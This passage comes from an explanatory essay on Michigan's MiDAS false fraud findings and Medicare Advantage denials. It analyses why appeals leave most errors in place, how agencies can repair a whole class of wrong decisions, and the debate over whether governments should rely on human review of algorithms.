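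But Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, so the settlement reached fewer than one in ten. Many of the others had paid nothing because the agency never collected from them, and some had paid too early to be included. State of Michigan (2022) explains that a deadline for suing the state limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Someone who suffered the same wrong but lost a tax refund that February received nothing from the settlement.

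### Why appeals leave most errors in place

Of the fraud cases in Michigan's review period, 4,955 had been resolved through appeals and 62,784 had not been appealed, so only about 7 per cent of the findings had gone through an appeal. One reason is that many of the errors arose when claimants never saw the questionnaire, and those claimants could easily miss the notice of the fraud finding too. Many people learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal.

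Appeals are also rare when patients know they have lost something. Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance that NaviHealth's patients had, often require a doctor to get approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which has the latest figures, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those denials, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures include denials in which software played no role.

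Of every 10,000 denials, 1,150 were appealed, and 928 of those appeals succeeded. The other 8,850 denials stood unchecked. If every appeal was decided correctly, the remaining errors are the wrong denials among those 8,850.

| Share of unappealed denials that are wrong | Wrong denials left in place | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 440 | 68% |
| 20% | 1,770 | 34% |
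| 50% | 4,425 | 17% |
| 80.7% | about 7,140 | 11.5% |

Appeals leave most errors in place if more than about 10.5 per cent of unappealed denials are wrong. The 80.7 per cent success rate of appeals is not a reliable estimate of that share, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF notes that missing paperwork may also explain some successful appeals. In those cases, the original denial may have been reasonable given the information the insurer had. Both points suggest that the error rate among unappealed denials is lower than the success rate of appeals.

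Other reasons for not appealing have little to do with the strength of the case. A patient may be too ill to appeal or may not know that she can. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, list cost, time and ignorance of legal rights among the barriers to challenging an automated decision in court. The differences between insurers are no clearer. If people appealed only their strongest cases, the insurer with the fewest appeals should lose the largest share of them. Kaiser's patients appealed just 1.6 per cent of denials but won only 51 per cent of those appeals, the lowest rate among the large insurers. (Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals.)

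Michigan is one of the few places where someone checked fraud findings that had not been appealed, and 70 per cent of them were wrong. In the year to September 2016, judges hearing appeals changed the agency's decision in 41 per cent of cases. Those appeals also covered other kinds of decision, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that people who do not appeal received the right decision.

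### Repairing a whole class of cases

An agency can prevent much of the harm by suspending a decision until the review is over. The delay costs the agency little when the decision is to collect a debt. Suppose 1,000 people each dispute a debt of $2,000, and half of them owe nothing. If the agency waits six months, it receives the $1 million it is owed six months late. If it collects at once, it also takes $1 million from people who owe nothing, some of whom will miss a rent payment.

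Waiting is more expensive when the decision would stop a regular payment, because the agency may never recover what it pays an ineligible person in the meantime. A quick review would limit that loss. The agency could also continue only part of the payment, but a claimant with no other income might still be unable to pay her rent.

Michigan has twice had to change when it collects unemployment benefit debts. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting MiDAS fraud debts until staff had reviewed and confirmed each one, the Associated Press reported. Claimants later sued over benefits paid during the pandemic, alleging that the agency had demanded repayment before it established whether they had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) describes a $55 million settlement affecting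 more than 23,000 workers. The agency must now wait to collect until people have exhausted their appeals and had a chance to request a waiver. The earlier reforms had put people in charge of fraud findings, but that alone does not stop the agency from collecting too soon.

Suspension helps only those who challenge a decision, unless a court or the agency applies it to everyone. The agency therefore also has to find everyone else affected by the same fault. For the double-counted wages, it could search for every claimant whose file shows two employers paying the same amount on the same day. A few of them will really have two such jobs, so someone would have to check before changing their awards.

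Checking each decision takes time, though, and people with wrong findings against them have to wait. Michigan finished its review in August 2017, nearly four years after MiDAS began. It could have cancelled all 40,195 computer-only findings at once. That would have cancelled about 6,000 findings that the review later upheld, but it would have ended about 34,200 wrong ones much sooner. When most decisions in a group are wrong, cancelling them all and then reopening the suspicious ones seems fairer than making everybody wait. Australia did something similar when it reduced the Robodebt debts to zero. Mass cancellation would make little sense if only 1 per cent of the decisions were wrong.

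Tracing also fails if the agency can't reach the people it identifies. In October 2016 it sent Mendyk a new decision, and the post office returned the letter. The agency had been taking money from her wages until that July, so it presumably could have found her through her employer.

The agency also has to correct the fault at its source, or it will harm the next claimant too. A new Michigan law required human verification of fraud findings, according to the Associated Press. That would have stopped MiDAS from acting alone, but nearly half of the findings involving investigators had been wrong as well. If the agency had stopped averaging wages and treating silence as fraud, it would have removed errors whether software or staff applied the rules. The agency must also correct any copies of the false information. Cahoo discovered the full amount of her debt on a credit report, and correcting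 the agency's own records would not by itself have changed what a lender saw there.

Compensation has to cover what people lost because of the error, including interest, bank charges and, where they can prove it, a lost home. Some losses are hard to value. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, acknowledged that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced" (State of Michigan, 2023). Claimants may also struggle to find someone to sue. The agency's supervisors escaped liability because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

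### Should governments rely on human review?

Michigan's experience could support requiring more human review or relying on it less. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues for relying on it less. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight, meaning a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, and that the policies legitimise flawed tools because an agency can point to its reviewers when critics object.

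Green would require the agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or does not suit the decision, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. Otherwise, the agency would have to show evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed form of oversight works. The agency would then make the justification public, and it could use the algorithm only after the algorithm had passed a democratic review.

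MiDAS would have struggled at the first stage, because the agency would have had to explain how a system that could not assess intent would identify intentional fraud. Adding reviewers would not have given the agency a good answer.

The best objection is that existing officials do not have to pass this test. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If an agency spends two years proving that a good tool works, people will be subject to worse human decisions in the meantime. Some reviewers also do help, as the call screeners in Allegheny County did, but an agency may not be able to show this until its reviewers have tried the tool.

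An agency could answer much of this objection with a trial that affects nobody. It could run the new system on several hundred old claims, give some of the recommendations to officers and compare their answers with what careful investigators find. In Michigan, a trial of that size would almost certainly have exposed an error rate near 85 per cent. It would be less useful for detecting errors that occur once in a thousand cases or harms that appear only after years of use.

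The American law professor Aziz Huq is more sceptical of human decisions. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he would rather improve machines than replace them with people, though he accepts that people may do some tasks better. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he argues that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. He also expects wealthier people to appeal more often. If they win undeserved corrections as well as deserved ones, appeals could increase both errors and inequality.

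Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated system. In statistics, a system is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the cases to which it gives a 70 per cent probability of fraud are fraudulent. Huq means more than this, and would have a compulsory audit or an ombudsman examine the overall error rate, who suffers from the errors and whether the designers could have done better with the technology available.

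His use of Michigan as evidence against human judgement is less convincing. He says that a 44 per cent rate of false fraud findings is not much better than flipping a coin. But suppose 100 flagged cases contain 15 real frauds and 85 mistakes, the proportions among the computer-only cases. Someone who flipped a coin for each case would confirm about half of both groups, so about 85 per cent of the confirmed findings would still be wrong. To reach 44 per cent without clearing any real frauds, staff would have to clear about 73 of the 85 mistakes. Michigan's investigators may not have done that well, since their cases may have been stronger from the start, but the 44 per cent figure doesn't show that they were guessing.

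A more basic problem for Huq is that a well-calibrated system can still be wrong about a person who can prove the error. If the system gives 100 claimants a 70 per cent chance of having a second job, about 30 of them have only one. Those 30 people would lose their benefits even if each had a payslip to show, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with the system's probabilities. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that decision-makers consider how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. Under that approach, high average accuracy would not by itself justify stopping somebody's only income.

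Huq could reply that the agency should collect payslips from all 100 claimants before the system decides, so that better evidence doesn't benefit only those who appeal. That would be fairer where the agency knows what evidence to ask for, but it often learns this from complaints. For example, Centrelink had to talk to claimants, but didn't need a model, to discover that people wrote "Maccas" for McDonald's.

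Defenders of human review also give reasons that do not depend on accuracy. Lyons and colleagues argue that being able to contest an important decision upholds a person's dignity and autonomy. In 65 responses to an Australian proposal for AI ethics principles, they found agreement that contesting decisions protects individuals, but much less agreement on what it should involve. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people raise emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, although they think people often review algorithms badly.

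Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, thinks people want a human decision-maker because they want to argue, understand and receive a justification from someone. A claimant who loses her benefit may reasonably want to know who is responsible and hear that person's reasons, and she could value this even if he does not change his mind. But Clyde doubts that the usual reviewer can provide it, since he works to strict instructions and has little power over the system. An officer who approves 300 files a day also does not talk to the claimants.

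Human review may harm some claimants even when others have a good conversation with a reviewer. If reviewers change more right decisions than wrong ones, some claimants will lose money they should have received so that others can have a human decision. Telling them that the process respected their dignity would do little to console them.

An agency could avoid much of that harm by separating the conversation from the power to override. One officer would explain the decision, listen to the claimant and help her find evidence. Anyone changing the outcome would need a reason they could document, such as a payslip that contradicts the match. The claimant would get an explanation and a person to hold to account, and the officer's unsupported hunches would do less damage. This would work well for disputes about wages but less well for decisions about a child's safety, because an experienced social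 worker may have a sound reason for concern before she can document it.
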